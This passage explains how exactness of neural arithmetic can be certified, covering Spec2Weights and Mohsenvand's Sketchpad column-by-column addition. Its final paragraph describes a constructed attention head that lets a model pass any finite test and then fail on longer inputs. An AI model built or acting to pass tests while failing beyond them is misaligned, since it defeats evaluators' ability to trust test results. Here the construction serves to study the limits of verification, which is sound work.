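Rounding can also matter, because the same network may give slightly different results on different hardware. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors if the sums inside each layer stay within a certain limit, whatever order the computer adds the terms in. A check of every input then counts as a proof. The paper certifies an 8-bit arithmetic unit this way, checking all 327,680 of its inputs in 4.5 seconds. A language model had written the network's weights directly, using small whole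 numbers or short binary fractions, which training rarely produces.

Mohsenvand found a way to certify addition for numbers of any length by limiting what the network reads. In Sketchpad, a small model that can read images receives one column at a time, with two digits and the incoming carry. It outputs the answer digit and the outgoing carry. An ordinary program writes these down and shows the model the next column. Each input digit can also be blank, so there are only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views.

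Mohsenvand gave a computer-checked proof that a model that handles every view correctly will make no errors at any length, provided the ordinary program works correctly. The model handled all 242 views correctly, with enough margin that small rounding differences would not change its answers. Larger differences can still cause errors. In an earlier version, storing the weights less precisely turned some clearly correct answers into clearly wrong ones.

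A sum with a long carry cascade is no harder for this system than any other, because each of its columns is one of the 242 views. But the ordinary program moves the carry from column to column, so the network never has to trace a cascade by itself.

The guarantee also depends on hiding the earlier steps from the network. Language models that write out their reasoning can read everything they have written so far, and Mohsenvand proves that no finite test can establish exactness for such models in general, because for any finite test, someone could build a model that passes it but fails on a longer problem. The proof uses an attention head that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The head's influence grows with the number of steps, but it changes the answer only when the text is longer than anything in the test.
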